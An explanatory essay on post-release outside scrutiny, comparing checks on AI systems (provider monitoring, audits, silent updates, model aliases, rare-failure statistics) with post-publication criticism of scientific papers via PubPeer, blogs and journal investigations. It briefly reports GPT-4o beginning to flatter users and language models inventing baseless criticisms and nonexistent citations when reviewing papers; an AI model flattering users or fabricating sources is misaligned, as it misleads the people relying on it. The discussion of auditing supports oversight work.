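# Outside Scrutiny of AI Systems After Release

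## What outside scrutiny after release is, and why it can find what formal review missed

Outside scrutiny after release is the examination of a published paper or a working AI system by people who neither built nor approved it. A biologist who notices the same photograph twice in someone else's article is doing this, and so is a chatbot user who gets an answer that never came up in the company's tests, even if she doesn't think of herself as examining anything. Scholarly journals have dealt with such criticism for far longer than AI companies have, and most of the vocabulary also applies to AI systems.

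Formal review is any check that a work must pass before it reaches the public, such as peer review at a journal, the developer's own pre-release tests, or approval by a regulator or by the hospital that buys the product. An outside critic is a person or organization that examines the work afterwards and did not build it, approve it or take a fee to approve it. An open channel lets anyone report or publish a fault. Examples include PubPeer (a website where readers comment on published papers), reporting forms, bounties (cash rewards for finding faults) and the press.

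### Outsiders, hired auditors and the provider's own monitors

The provider, meaning the organisation that runs an AI system and decides when it changes, also finds some problems itself after release. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company announced on June 6, 2025 that it was rolling back a version of its o4-mini model, less than a week old, because automated monitoring tools had detected a rise in flagged content. This discovery did not depend on outside complaints, whereas in April users had been the ones to notice that GPT-4o had begun to flatter them.

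Audits are harder to classify as outside scrutiny. An audit is a planned measurement of a system's behaviour against a stated standard by someone other than its maker, and a re-audit repeats the measurement after time has passed or the system has changed. Academics sometimes audit a system uninvited, which makes them outside critics like any other. But when the provider commissions the audit, it has a say in the scope and in what the public can read. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes a fairly demanding proposal that requires auditors to be free of commercial and political influence, but even this would let auditors and companies publish a summary or a redacted version and keep the full report for boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators.

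Written commitments fall well short of that proposal. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades what the companies promise. OpenAI scored 50% for external review because it committed to outside checks on its security controls and outside stress tests of its safeguards, but it did not commit to an audit of its risk assessments. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI scored 10% each. Practice may be no better. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a scoping review of audits of whole AI systems rather than single components, found that most of the audits it covered had no external, independent auditor. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) points out that the results of internal audits rarely reach anyone outside the company, so outsiders have little reason to trust them.

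Outside critics are independent, but they have less access to the system. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) sorts examiners by how much they can see. Internal teams have white-box access, which covers the model's internals and its training pipeline. Trusted third-party auditors typically get documentation and some testing under controlled conditions. Independent researchers, civil-society groups and ordinary users have black-box access, which means they can only enter inputs and read the outputs. Outsiders can therefore often show that a system fails, but much less often why.

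### From a fault to a checked repair

An outsider's discovery of a fault does no good until somebody acts on it. The process has four steps. First, someone finds the fault. Second, someone, usually the same person, reports it to the journal, the provider or the public. Third, the journal or provider responds, perhaps with a corrective action. For a paper, that means a correction, a retraction or an expression of concern, which is a notice that the paper may be unreliable. For an AI system, it means a fix, a rollback to an earlier version or a withdrawal. Fourth, somebody other than the responder checks whether the response worked.

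The process can fail at any of these points. A user may notice a wrong answer and not report it. A report may go unanswered. A provider may fix the answer to one phrasing of a question but not another. The final check is probably the easiest step to skip, since by then the critic has had a reply and the provider considers the matter closed.

### Why a clean test leaves room for thousands of failures

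It may seem odd that strangers with black-box access should find anything that professionals with full access missed. Much of the explanation is volume.

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 test prompts, chosen to represent what users will ask, and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ prompts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for $p$ gives roughly $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Drug-safety specialists call this the rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how they use it to put a 95% upper limit on the risk of a side effect that never appeared in a trial. For 10,000 prompts without a failure, the limit is 3 in 10,000. A service with 100 million conversations a day could then fail up to 30,000 times a day, even though the developer saw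 no failures in testing. To lower the limit to ten failures a day, the developer would need to run 30 million prompts without a failure.

Thirty thousand is an upper limit. The true number might be zero, and the same drug-safety paper warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. But the true number could also be higher, because the limit assumes that the test detects every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who pool medical studies, recommends asking of any report of zero harms how thorough the methods of detection were. If an automatic grader scores the test answers and cannot recognise a certain kind of bad answer, finding no failures in 10,000 answers is no evidence that this kind is rare. The rule also applies to subgroups, but the limits are much higher because fewer prompts represent each one. If only 50 of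 the 10,000 prompts resembled what teenagers write, a test with no failures is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 6% among teenagers.

Real evaluation sets are often smaller than the one in this example. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put them at hundreds to thousands of queries, against billions of queries a day for deployed models. They also draw attention to a complication that side effects in a trial do not have in quite this form: a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Each prompt therefore has an elicitation probability, the chance that it draws out the unwanted behaviour on a single try, and a prompt that passed its one test may still have a small elicitation probability above zero. Over $n$ prompts with elicitation probabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_n$, the chance of at least one failure is

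$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i),$$

which creeps towards certainty as $n$ grows, so long as the individual probabilities do not shrink away.

Jones and colleagues (several of them at Anthropic) turn this into a method that developers can use before release. They measure the elicitation probability of every prompt in a small test set, take the ten highest, and convert each into a score, $-\log(-\log p)$. Extreme-value theory suggests that the highest scores should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so they fit a line and extend it. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time. They were too low, which is the dangerous error here, 34% of the time.

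Formal review can therefore forecast behaviour beyond its own sample size, but the forecasts assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge. That assumption tends to fail after release. Vadlamani and colleagues list some of the reasons, including that data shift over time, people change their behaviour in response to the system's output, and they find uses for it that nobody planned. A developer can also tune a product to a test it knows in advance, as Volkswagen did with its diesel engines, which is harder to do when an outside critic uses a test the developer has never seen.

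### Many readers, and what they share

A similar calculation applies to a paper's readers. If 200 people read a paper independently and each has a 2% chance of noticing a certain error, the chance that all of them miss it is $0.98^{200}$, or about 1.8%. Referees read more closely, but if three of them read independently and each has a 30% chance of noticing the error, the chance that all three miss it is still about 34%. These figures are invented, though not unreasonable, and under them the 200 casual readers are much less likely to miss the error than the three referees.

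This reasoning assumes that readers miss errors independently. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the error lies in a blind spot common to the whole field, such as a statistical habit that everyone learned from the same textbook. Then the chance that all 200 readers miss it is at least 30%, and it would still be at least 30% with 2,000 readers who had the same training. The same applies to checks on AI systems. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes a protocol for grading audits by their independence, and cautions that an estimate from several checks can carry less independent information than their number implies. For tests in which outside experts attack a system, the protocol also includes the question of whether the testers share a substrate with the system.

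Outsiders' varied backgrounds are a better argument for outside scrutiny than their numbers. A nurse, a speaker of a minority language or a researcher from another discipline has different blind spots from the usual reviewers, and can be more useful than another hundred of them.

### What it costs

Having more readers also makes false alarms more likely. If each of the 200 readers has a 1% chance of wrongly believing they have found an error in a sound paper, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 87%. An editor or provider that opens a channel should expect complaints about sound work, and must pay someone competent to read them.

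Some alarms are hard to classify as true or false. COMPAS is a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that its false positives fell disproportionately on Black defendants. The developer replied that its scores met a different standard of fairness, calibration, under which a given score should mean the same risk in every group. Vadlamani and colleagues infer that, without an agreed standard, analyses of the same data can reach opposite conclusions. The two sides disagreed about which kind of error matters, so more data would not have settled the dispute.

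Providers also receive many duplicate reports. If a fault occurs 30,000 times a day and one affected user in a thousand writes in, the provider gets 30 reports a day of the same problem. The number of reports reflects the size of the audience at least as much as the seriousness of the fault. Some reports come from hostile critics, such as competitors, dismissed employees or people with political grievances. These critics can still be right, so nobody can sort good reports from bad by who sent them.

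Well-known systems also get more scrutiny. A chatbot with 100 million daily conversations has many potential critics, but a tool that screens job applicants for one employer may handle only 2,000 cases a day. At 3 failures in 10,000, it would fail less than once a day, and the applicant affected would have no way to compare results with anyone else. A lack of public criticism of such a system is therefore very weak evidence that it works. Outside scrutiny also begins only after release, so faults already affect people while critics look for them. *Can AI be Auditable?* raises that objection even to formal external audits that wait until after deployment.

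### What an update can change

A published paper stays mostly unchanged, and any correction carries its own date. Ordinary software changes, but each version has a fixed number. When a security researcher reports a flaw through CVE, the public register of software vulnerabilities, the entry names the affected versions, so anyone can check whether their own copy is affected. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) argue in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that this does not work for hosted AI systems. A model's name refers to a service that the provider assembles from many parts at each request, and the provider can change most of those parts without changing the name.

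*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) divides an AI system into three layers. The model layer holds the weights, the numbers that training produces. Further training changes them, as does compressing the model to make it cheaper to run. The system layer surrounds the model and includes the system prompt (standing instructions the provider places before the user's text), the filters that screen requests and answers, the routing that decides which model handles a request, and the amount of computation each answer may use. The surface layer is the product people use. A chatbot app may behave differently from the API, the interface through which other software calls the model.

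OpenAI's notes include examples of changes made outside the model weights. In October 2025, the company began routing some sensitive conversations to an updated GPT-5 Instant instead of slower reasoning models. On January 22, 2026, it changed a system prompt to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by default. In May, it removed canvas, a writing and coding workspace, from two models in the app.

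The oddest entry concerns thinking time, the effort a reasoning model spends before it answers. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI lowered two of the settings on purpose and a third, called Extended, by accident. It restored Extended on February 4. A critic who tested Extended on January 9 and again on January 20 could have found a real difference with no new model to explain it. Abraham and Bucknall use the term "silent update" for a change that no disclosure ties to a named version and an effective date. The accidental change seems to have been a silent update until it was noticed, since OpenAI could hardly have announced a change it did not intend.

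### Identifiers, aliases and snapshots

A programmer calls a model through an API by using an identifier, the name the provider has given the model. Some identifiers are snapshots, which each stand for one fixed version of the model. Others are aliases, which the provider may point at a different snapshot at any time. A programmer can't reliably tell which kind an identifier is from its name, as these examples from the providers' documentation show.

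| Identifier | Provider | What it leads to |
|---|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 | Anthropic | One dated snapshot |
| claude-sonnet-4-5 | Anthropic | Alias for the newest dated snapshot of version 4.5 |
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | Anthropic | One snapshot, despite the missing date |
| gpt-5.6 | OpenAI | Alias that routes to gpt-5.6-sol |
| chat-latest | OpenAI | Alias for the Instant model currently in ChatGPT |
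| gemini-flash-latest | Google | Alias that moves with every new release |

OpenAI's *Chat Latest* page says the snapshot behind that alias will change regularly. Google gives two weeks' notice by email before it moves a "latest" alias, and says only that its stable models "usually don't change". Specialists have made mistakes about the case in the third row of the table. Abraham and Bucknall cite claude-sonnet-4-6 as an example of an alias, but Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the better authority on Anthropic's names, describes that reading as a common misconception. From the 4.6 generation on, a name without a date is itself the snapshot, and an updated version gets a new name.

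Even a snapshot does not completely fix a system's behaviour. Anthropic keeps the weights behind an identifier constant but reserves the right to change the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them, and acknowledges that such changes occasionally alter behaviour a little. A critic who retests a fault she reported, using the same snapshot identifier, might get a hundred clean answers in a row. By the rule of three, the fault could still appear in up to 3% of attempts. If it is gone, the fix may be in a filter that the provider can later loosen without changing the identifier.

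## Anonymous criticism of published papers: PubPeer and a blog closed by legal threats

A published paper doesn't change while critics examine it, so measuring what outsiders add to formal review is easier in scholarly publishing than in AI. Medical editors have also tested formal review by planting errors in manuscripts and counting how many the referees reported.

### What referees miss

In 1998 Godlee and two colleagues took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, inserted eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. They randomly divided the reviewers into five groups with different conditions to test whether reviewers do better work when they don't know who wrote the paper, or when they must sign their reports. The 221 reports they got back commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses. The group averages ranged only from 1.7 to 2.1, so neither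 hiding the authors' names nor requiring signatures affected how many weaknesses reviewers found. According to *The Peer Review Process*, a later review of the field, nobody found more than five.

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes a larger experiment at the *BMJ*, which randomly assigned 607 reviewers to face-to-face training, a self-taught package or no training, and sent them all the same three papers. Each paper contained nine major and five minor errors of method. Between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each one, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about predatory publishers and peer review. Training had only a slight effect. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, which they read before any training, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

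That is a detection rate of about 30% per error, but some errors may be much easier to notice than others. Suppose each referee has a 60% chance of noticing each of three errors and a 15% chance of noticing each of the other six, which also averages 30%. At least one of three referees working independently will then catch a given easy error 94% of the time, but all three will miss a given hard one 61% of the time. Adding a fourth referee with the same training lowers that only to 52%.

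Counting the errors that referees find may be a little unfair to them. One reviewer from a *BMJ* experiment of this kind wrote to Times Higher Education that the paper was so plainly unpublishable that the review listed three fatal flaws and offered more on request. That reviewer thought three errors out of eight were enough. But this doesn't excuse reviewers who let a bad paper through, since they had found no fatal flaw to stop at. In the trial by Schroter and colleagues, reviewers who did not reject the papers found fewer errors than those who did. Fewer than 40% of those who did not reject noticed that the randomization was biased, compared with more than 60% of those who did.

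Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The effectiveness of peer review in identifying issues leading to retractions*, studied real problems rather than planted errors, using 260 referee reports on 160 papers that journals had published and later retracted. Only 21 of the reports advised rejection, while 128 advised acceptance or minor changes. In 68 reports the referee had raised at least one problem connected with the eventual retraction, and in 27 the referee had praised the aspect of the paper that later led to its retraction. Referees noticed problems with the results more often (in 48 of 135 reports) than plagiarism (in 11 of 103).

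This sample leaves out every bad paper that referees stopped, so we can't use it to measure how well peer review works as a filter. It is also incomplete because reviewers chose whether to share their reports, and about 102 of the papers have only one report. It does describe what reaches outside critics, which is mostly papers whose known referees had not raised the problem.

### PubPeer, and a rival that required real names

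Before 2012, a reader who noticed an error in a paper could write to the journal. According to Science Integrity Digest, the blog of the microbiologist Elisabeth Bik, this was cumbersome and took months, and other readers had trouble finding out whether anyone had commented on a paper. In late 2012 the neuroscientist Brandon Stell and the brothers Richard and George Smith launched PubPeer, a website for post-publication review, or criticism of scholarly papers after they appear. The founders remained anonymous until 2015.

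PubPeer users can comment on any publication with a standard catalogue number, such as a DOI, and may sign or stay anonymous. Anonymous users get a species name as a pseudonym and a secret key for logging in. According to PubPeer's *Frequently asked questions*, a moderator reads each anonymous comment before it appears, which can take up to a week, though users who have earned the moderators' trust can skip the queue. The moderators want statements that any reader can verify from public sources, usually from the paper itself. They forbid allegations of misconduct, so a commenter may show that two images match but may not write that the authors faked one.

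The verification rule makes PubPeer a poor outlet for whistleblowers. Someone who watched a colleague invent data knows more than any reader, but has to sign the comment and provide strong evidence, and even then the moderators decide case by case. The typical commenter, like an outsider with black-box access to an AI system, can show that something is wrong but often can't show how it happened.

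PubPeer's moderators reject obviously mistaken comments but don't review the science, and the site doesn't guarantee that comments are true. It automatically alerts a paper's authors and gives them a permanent right to reply under their own names. It rarely removes a comment, even after a convincing reply or a formal correction, because other readers may have the same question.

A year after PubPeer's launch, the US National Institutes of Health introduced PubMed Commons, which built comments into PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. This gave it a far more prominent location than PubPeer's. But it required real names, and it closed in March 2018 after readers had commented on only 6,000 of the index's 28 million articles. Bik suspects that the real-name rule was the main reason. Academics depend on one another for references, promotions and collaborations, and signed criticism can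 put all of these at risk. On PubPeer, where people could choose whether to sign their comments, anonymous comments quickly became more common than signed ones.

### The blog that had to close

From July to December 2012, Paul Brookes, a researcher at the University of Rochester Medical Center, ran an anonymous blog called Science Fraud. Readers emailed him complaints about papers, mostly in the life sciences. He checked the images with forensic Photoshop add-ons from the US Office of Research Integrity and posted the complaints he could confirm. About three quarters concerned western blots, images in which dark bands show proteins. Typically, the same band seemed to be presented as the result of two different experiments, or someone had spliced an image without saying so.

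Legal threats forced Brookes to close his blog in January 2013, when he had written up 274 papers. He had another 223 papers that had passed the same checks but that he never publicised. In *Internet publicity of data problems in the bioscience literature*, Brookes (2014) counted the actions journals had taken on both groups by December 2013.

| | Criticised in public | Criticised in private |
|---|---|---|
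| Papers corrected | 17.2% (47 of 274) | 2.2% (5 of 223) |
| Papers retracted | 5.8% (16 of 274) | 0.9% (2 of 223) |
| Laboratories with at least one correction or retraction | 28 of 75 | 6 of 62 |
| Average share of flagged papers acted on, in those laboratories | 62% | 27% |
| Average year of publication | 2007.5 | 2004.8 |

Journals took corrective action on 23% of the public papers and 3.1% of the private ones, a sevenfold difference.

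The blog's closure largely determined which complaints became public. Brookes had meant to post the remaining ones too, and stopped because of a legal threat, not because he doubted their quality. Otherwise the comparison would be of little use, because critics usually publicise their best cases and keep quiet about the doubtful ones. The anonymous correspondents had also copied their complaints in both groups to journals, universities and funders. If those messages arrived, the editors knew about the private papers as well, and those complaints lacked only a public audience. The two groups had similar numbers of suspect images per paper (2.3 and 2.5) and appeared in journals of similar standing. This is close to a natural experiment, in which an outside event divides the cases much as a researcher would by tossing a coin.

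Age probably explains part of the sevenfold difference, though. When the complaints came in, the average public paper was about five years old and the average private paper about eight, and Brookes mentions that the Office of Research Integrity has a six-year limit on investigating misconduct. Age seems to have mattered within the public group too, where the corrected papers dated on average from 2009 and those that drew no action from 2007.

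Journals also had less time to act on the private complaints, which readers sent in between November 2012 and January 2013. That left roughly 11 to 13 months before the final count, compared with about 17 months for the earliest public complaints. The blog was still running during the last two months of 2012, while private complaints were arriving, so Brookes must have decided what to post first. He maintains that he did not select papers, because every one would have had its turn. That may well be so, but if he tended to start with newer or more striking cases, the groups already differed before the blog closed. This might also explain the difference in age between the groups, which he could not fully account for.

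Brookes vetted all 497 papers alone, and he knew which had been criticized publicly when he recorded the outcomes. He could not confirm that every journal had received its complaint, and sometimes relied only on an anonymous correspondent's statement that it had. Because he can't publish the list of papers, nobody else can repeat the count.

Counting papers also makes the evidence look larger than it is, because corrections and retractions were clustered by laboratory. An institution that finds one bad paper from a laboratory may look at the others. When laboratories are counted instead, 37% of those in the public group had at least one paper corrected or retracted, against 10% in the private group. This nearly fourfold difference is still unlikely to be due to chance. A few months' extra waiting and three years' difference in age could explain some of it, but probably not most. Publicity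 very likely helped, even if the figure of seven is uncertain.

Even so, more than three quarters of the publicly criticised papers had drawn no action by the end of 2013. Brookes says one journal with five suspect papers left 15 follow-up emails unanswered. In another case, he reported fabricated data in a supplementary file and found three months later that the journal's website had a new file with the bad data replaced. There was no correction notice, though journal readers assume that nothing changes without a dated one. More than a year later, the journal still had not acknowledged this silent update.

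### Three medical journals where little turned up

In *The Role of PubPeer Comments in Alerting Editors to Serious Problems*, Wager and Veitch examined all PubPeer comments on articles in *BMC Medicine*, *The BMJ* and *The Lancet* from October 2013 to the end of 2016, instead of starting from vetted complaints. They sorted the comments separately, then settled their differences. There were 177 comments on 99 research articles. Seven alleged fraud or plagiarism or mentioned an investigation into it, though four of these were vague. Five pointed out errors, mainly wrong trial registration numbers. Wager and Veitch judged that only these 12 comments, 7% of the total, might require action by the journal. A third of all the comments were little more than a link.

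When asked, the editors said they had not known about the PubPeer posts. They had generally heard of the problems from other sources and had already issued three corrections and two expressions of concern.

This doesn't contradict Brookes. He asked what became of complaints he had already judged serious, while Wager and Veitch asked how many of all comments were serious. If 7% of a site's comments are serious and journals act on 23% of those, 1,000 comments lead to about 16 corrective actions. The fields also differ. Clinical trial reports seldom contain the western blots that supplied most of Brookes's cases, and PubPeer's users comment more on basic science. Finally, Brookes's correspondents wrote to the journals directly, whereas an editor may never see a comment posted only on a website.

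Most of the 177 comments in the same data were signed, because 106 of them had been imported to PubPeer from PubMed Commons, where commenters used their names. Commenters signed 26 of the 29 comments that raised questions about methods, but only two of the seven that concerned fraud. Readers of these journals, at least, were willing to dispute a colleague's statistics under their own names, so anonymity may matter mainly when the criticism implies dishonesty.

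Editors may be paying more attention now. When The Scientist asked a handful of journals some years ago whether they monitored sites like PubPeer, the answers were mixed. Rockefeller University Press' *PubPeer workflow*, an internal guide, describes a PubPeer Manager who receives alerts about new posts, logs them in a spreadsheet and decides who should investigate. For papers more than ten years old, staff look for duplicated images but normally skip the full forensic check. A resulting correction or retraction need not mention PubPeer, so readers may never learn that an outside critic prompted it, and a count of critics' successes based only on these notices will be too low.

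### One problem paper in five

The largest count comes from Ortega and Delgado-Quirós (2023), in *How do journals deal with problematic articles*. They copied comments from PubPeer in 2019 and 2020 and used keywords to classify 17,244 papers by type of comment. Commenters had reported errors, flawed methods, manipulated data or images, or publishing fraud such as plagiarism in 14,290 of the papers. Journals had issued a correction, an expression of concern or a retraction for 3,070 of these, or 21.5%.

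The rate was about the same for manipulation (20.5%), by far the largest group with 10,989 papers, as for honest errors (21.1%), which ought to be easier to admit. It was somewhat higher for publishing fraud, at 29.4%. The rate varied more between journals than between types of complaint. The *Journal of Biological Chemistry* had issued notices for 38% of its problem papers and *Oncotarget* for 13%.

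Journals act slowly, so the most recent papers in the sample had less time to be corrected or retracted. On average, corrections came 296 days after a PubPeer comment and retractions 541 days after. Ortega and Delgado-Quirós allow for this by extending the trend from older papers in a straight line, and estimate 34% for papers published in 2019. A later count would be needed to confirm that figure.

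The average wait for a retraction, 541 days, is longer than Brookes could follow nearly any paper in either group he compared, so his 16 retractions against two may reflect which cases moved fast more than which would end in retraction. Corrections typically take less than a year, so his figures for those, 47 against five, are more reliable.

The 21.5% figure is close to Brookes's 23%, but there is no private group to compare it with, so it can't show that PubPeer caused any of the notices. The psychologist Dorothy Bishop points out on her blog, deevybee (2026), that many people post on PubPeer only to record that a journal has already retracted a paper. She therefore read the comments on 800 articles and coded whether the comment or the retraction came first. Of the highly cited papers that journals had retracted between 2021 and 2025, 58% had an earlier PubPeer comment, compared with the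 10 to 20% she had expected.

Her 58% is the share of highly cited retracted papers that had already drawn criticism on PubPeer, whereas the 21.5% is the share of papers seriously criticized there that got a notice. Highly cited papers have more readers than most, and an earlier comment may not be what led the editor to act. Still, the 58% is hard to reconcile with the idea that journals usually find these problems before outsiders do.

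### Unfounded complaints and lawsuits

Nobody knows how many of the complaints are wrong. PubPeer doesn't check whether they are true, and Ortega and Delgado-Quirós concede that some of the 14,290 papers they studied may not deserve a notice. The number is hard to get because journals don't announce investigations that they drop, according to the Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP. "No action" can therefore mean that an editor cleared the paper, ignored the complaint or is still looking into it. This uncertainty makes it hard to judge the journals. If a third of the complaints were unfounded, and none of those led to a notice, the response rate for the sound ones would be 32% instead of 21.5%. If half were unfounded, it would be 43%.

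PubPeer warns commenters against mistaking some common, innocent features of images for signs of manipulation. Two panels of a figure may share a control band because both come from one gel. Photographs of neighbouring bits of tissue may overlap. Image compression leaves blocks that look like traces of cutting and pasting when someone turns up the contrast. A non-scientist who comments on PubPeer admitted in a reply on Bik's blog that professionals had spent many hours correcting their comments, but believed the comments had also helped to expose real problems. Bik replied that amateurs are welcome once they have learned what to look for.

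A mistaken comment is a serious problem for the accused, because it stays online and the critic is anonymous. Brookes, whose whole study relied on anonymous correspondents, accepted that rivals could use anonymity for sabotage. He thought moderation might prevent this but doubted that anyone would pay for moderators with the right training.

Some authors have responded to criticism with legal threats or lawsuits. Threats were enough to close Brookes's blog, whether or not his posts were accurate. According to Science Integrity Digest, a scientist with many flagged papers claimed that PubPeer comments had cost him a job offer, and he sued PubPeer for the internet addresses of the anonymous commenters. PubPeer won. In 2016 it also stopped recording commenters' addresses, so that it would have none to hand over if another court ordered it to. By 2019, when Bik wrote about the case, users had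 flagged 77 of the scientist's papers and journals had retracted more than 20.

Winning in court didn't remove the legal danger. PubPeer's ban on misconduct allegations protects authors from abuse and the site from defamation suits, and moderators consider whether they could prove each comment's truth to a judge. PubPeer warns commenters, "If you can't afford to defend yourself, you lose." A critic with a sound complaint but no money for a legal defense may reasonably decide to say nothing, and studies of published comments will miss such withheld criticism.

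### Software that looks for errors

Software can check far more papers than any volunteer. An early example is statcheck, a program that recalculates the statistical results reported in a paper and looks for inconsistencies. Its account posted automatic reports on PubPeer about thousands of papers. Ortega and Delgado-Quirós had to remove 11,469 such automated posts, 13% of the posts they had collected, before studying comments by human readers.

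Checking arithmetic is fairly safe to automate because a reader can repeat the calculation. Automated image checking has worked less well. PubPeer's moderators say that commenters almost never interpret the output of automatic image-analysis tools correctly, and the moderators usually reject comments that rely on it.

Language models can check a paper's reasoning as well as its calculations and images, and journals are beginning to use them before publication. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* (Zimmer and Bousquet, 2026) reports that the editor of *NEJM AI* plans to decide on papers within seven days by weighing assessments from an associate editor, ChatGPT and Gemini. Zimmer and Bousquet, the current and former editors of a pharmacology journal, think such systems can help catch plagiarism and statistical inconsistencies. But they warn that the models also produce plausible but baseless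 criticisms of a paper's methods and cite sources that don't exist. They also complain that the makers of the screening software large publishers already use keep its workings secret so that fraudsters can't adapt, which leaves an editor who receives a "high risk" alert with little to judge it by.

To judge such an alert, an editor needs to know the tool's hit rate (the share of bad papers it flags), its false-alarm rate (the share of sound papers it flags) and how common bad papers are. Zimmer and Bousquet estimate that about 2% of published papers come from paper mills, companies that mass-produce fake papers for sale. If a hypothetical tool flagged 90% of paper-mill papers and 5% of other papers, then out of 10,000 published papers it would flag 180 of the 200 fakes and 490 of the 9,800 others, so almost three quarters of its alerts would be wrong. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, about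 a third would be wrong.

The same tool's alerts are much more reliable on papers that readers have already reported. If half of those papers really are bad, about 95% of its alerts on them will be right, provided that it doesn't make the same mistakes as the readers. Rockefeller University Press follows roughly this order. When a reader posts on PubPeer, a staff member reads the post before anyone runs ImageTwin, an image-checking program, on the paper's figures.

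## What journals did with reports of faulty papers

Since 2017, researchers around Ben Mol at Monash University in Melbourne have been writing to journals about clinical studies whose data they don't trust. *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* (Shivantha, Au and colleagues, 2025) records the status, as of April 30, 2024, of 891 of these reports to 206 journals.

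The group found its first suspicious papers while preparing systematic reviews and treatment guidelines. It then checked other work by the same authors and newly published trials. It eventually developed a checklist covering seven areas, including whether the drop-out rate and the patients' characteristics at the start of the trial are plausible. When a paper raised concerns in several areas, or had one glaring fault, the group emailed the details to the editor and publisher and asked for an investigation. It wrote again if six months passed without news. The 891 papers are not a representative sample of women's health research. Authors in Egypt wrote 674 of them, probably in part because the group pursued authors it already suspected.

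Journals had decided 263 of the cases. They retracted 152 papers, issued expressions of concern about 75, corrected 6 and took no action on 30. The other 628 cases were still open, and about three quarters of the journals had not decided any of their cases.

| Year of first email | Papers reported | Retraction or expression of concern | Correction or no action | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
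| 2017–2019 | 21 | 19 | 1 | 1 |
| 2020 | 62 | 44 | 2 | 16 |
| 2021 | 187 | 82 | 9 | 96 |
| 2022 | 351 | 66 | 12 | 273 |
| 2023 | 199 | 16 | 12 | 171 |
| January–April 2024 | 71 | 0 | 0 | 71 |

### A median wait that includes unfinished cases

The median time to a decision was 38 months, and journals decided only 13% of cases within a year. This median accounts for the cases that have no decision yet, which are the majority. A median of the decided cases alone would be too short, because it would include a report from January 2023 only if the journal had decided it in less than 16 months.

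Shivantha and colleagues therefore used a Kaplan–Meier curve, a method from survival research, where some patients are still alive when a study ends. It estimates the share of cases still open after a time $t$ as

$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t} \left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right),$$

where $d_i$ is the number of decisions that came after a wait of exactly $t_i$, and $n_i$ is the number of cases still open and under observation just before that point. The median is the time at which $S(t)$ falls to one half.

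Suppose a critic sent five reports four years ago and five more a year ago. Journals decide one of the older reports within a year of receiving it, so $S$, the estimated share of reports still undecided, drops to 0.9. The five newer reports then leave the calculation because their second year isn't over. Four older reports remain. If journals decide two of those in the third year, $S$ drops to 0.9 × 2/4 = 0.45. The median wait is then between two and three years, although journals have decided only three of the ten reports.

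The method assumes that journals will handle recent reports as quickly as older ones. That may be optimistic, since the group sent 62 reports in 2020 and 351 in 2022, and editors may not have had more time to deal with them. The raw numbers agree with the curve at least for the reports from 2021. After 28 to 40 months, journals had decided 49% of them.

### Would journals uphold the open cases too?

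Of the 263 decisions, 86% were retractions or expressions of concern. Shivantha and colleagues take this as a sign that they are good at identifying bad papers. But the share will fall to 25% if the journals clear the papers in all the open cases, and rise to 96% if they uphold all the reports.

The decided cases may differ from the others because editors might settle the obvious ones first. Taylor & Francis upheld 99% of the complaints it decided and Wiley-Blackwell 68%, so publishers seem to apply different standards or to have received different kinds of papers. An expression of concern doesn't establish that a paper is wrong, so counting it as a confirmed complaint slightly overstates how often the critics were right.

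The oldest reports give a better idea of what happens to slow cases. The group reported 83 papers up to the end of 2020, and journals have retracted or issued expressions of concern about 63 of them. Even if journals clear all 17 that are still open, the share retracted or given an expression of concern will be 76%. Slow cases are therefore probably not generally weak, though the group may have started with the worst papers it knew of.

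Journals have acted less often on more recent reports. They had reached decisions on 28 of the papers from 2023, and took no action on 12 of them. The later complaints may have been weaker, but journals may also dismiss complaints faster than they retract papers. Journals sometimes dismiss a complaint without examining the evidence. *Responses to concerns raised about publications don’t address the concerns raised* (Bolland, Avenell and Grey, 2023) describes reporting statistical anomalies in a group of trials to the journals concerned. None of the replies addressed the anomalies, and the journals planned no action on most of the trials.

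Meanwhile, doctors may rely on the results. One trial of a "fetal pillow", a device for raising the baby's head during a caesarean, dominated the combined analysis behind a guideline. According to Shivantha and colleagues, the guideline changed only after the trial was retracted, five years after critics first raised concerns.

### Who investigates, and why it takes so long

Most of the journals' procedures come from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a charity whose guidelines bind its member journals. Under COPE's *Cooperation between research institutions and journals on research integrity* (2024), the author's university or other employer should investigate possible misconduct, while the journal is responsible for correcting the published record. An editor normally asks the authors for an explanation and contacts the employer if the answer is unsatisfactory. The editor may contact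 the employer first if the authors might destroy evidence.

The researcher's employer has a conflict of interest, since a finding of fraud damages its reputation and may cost it grants. COPE wants the person who handles a case to have no involvement with the researcher or project, but that person still works for the institution. An investigation may also leave the published papers unchanged. *Quality of reports of investigations of research integrity by academic institutions* mentions a case in which an institution found improper conduct over authorship, but journals corrected none of the affected papers.

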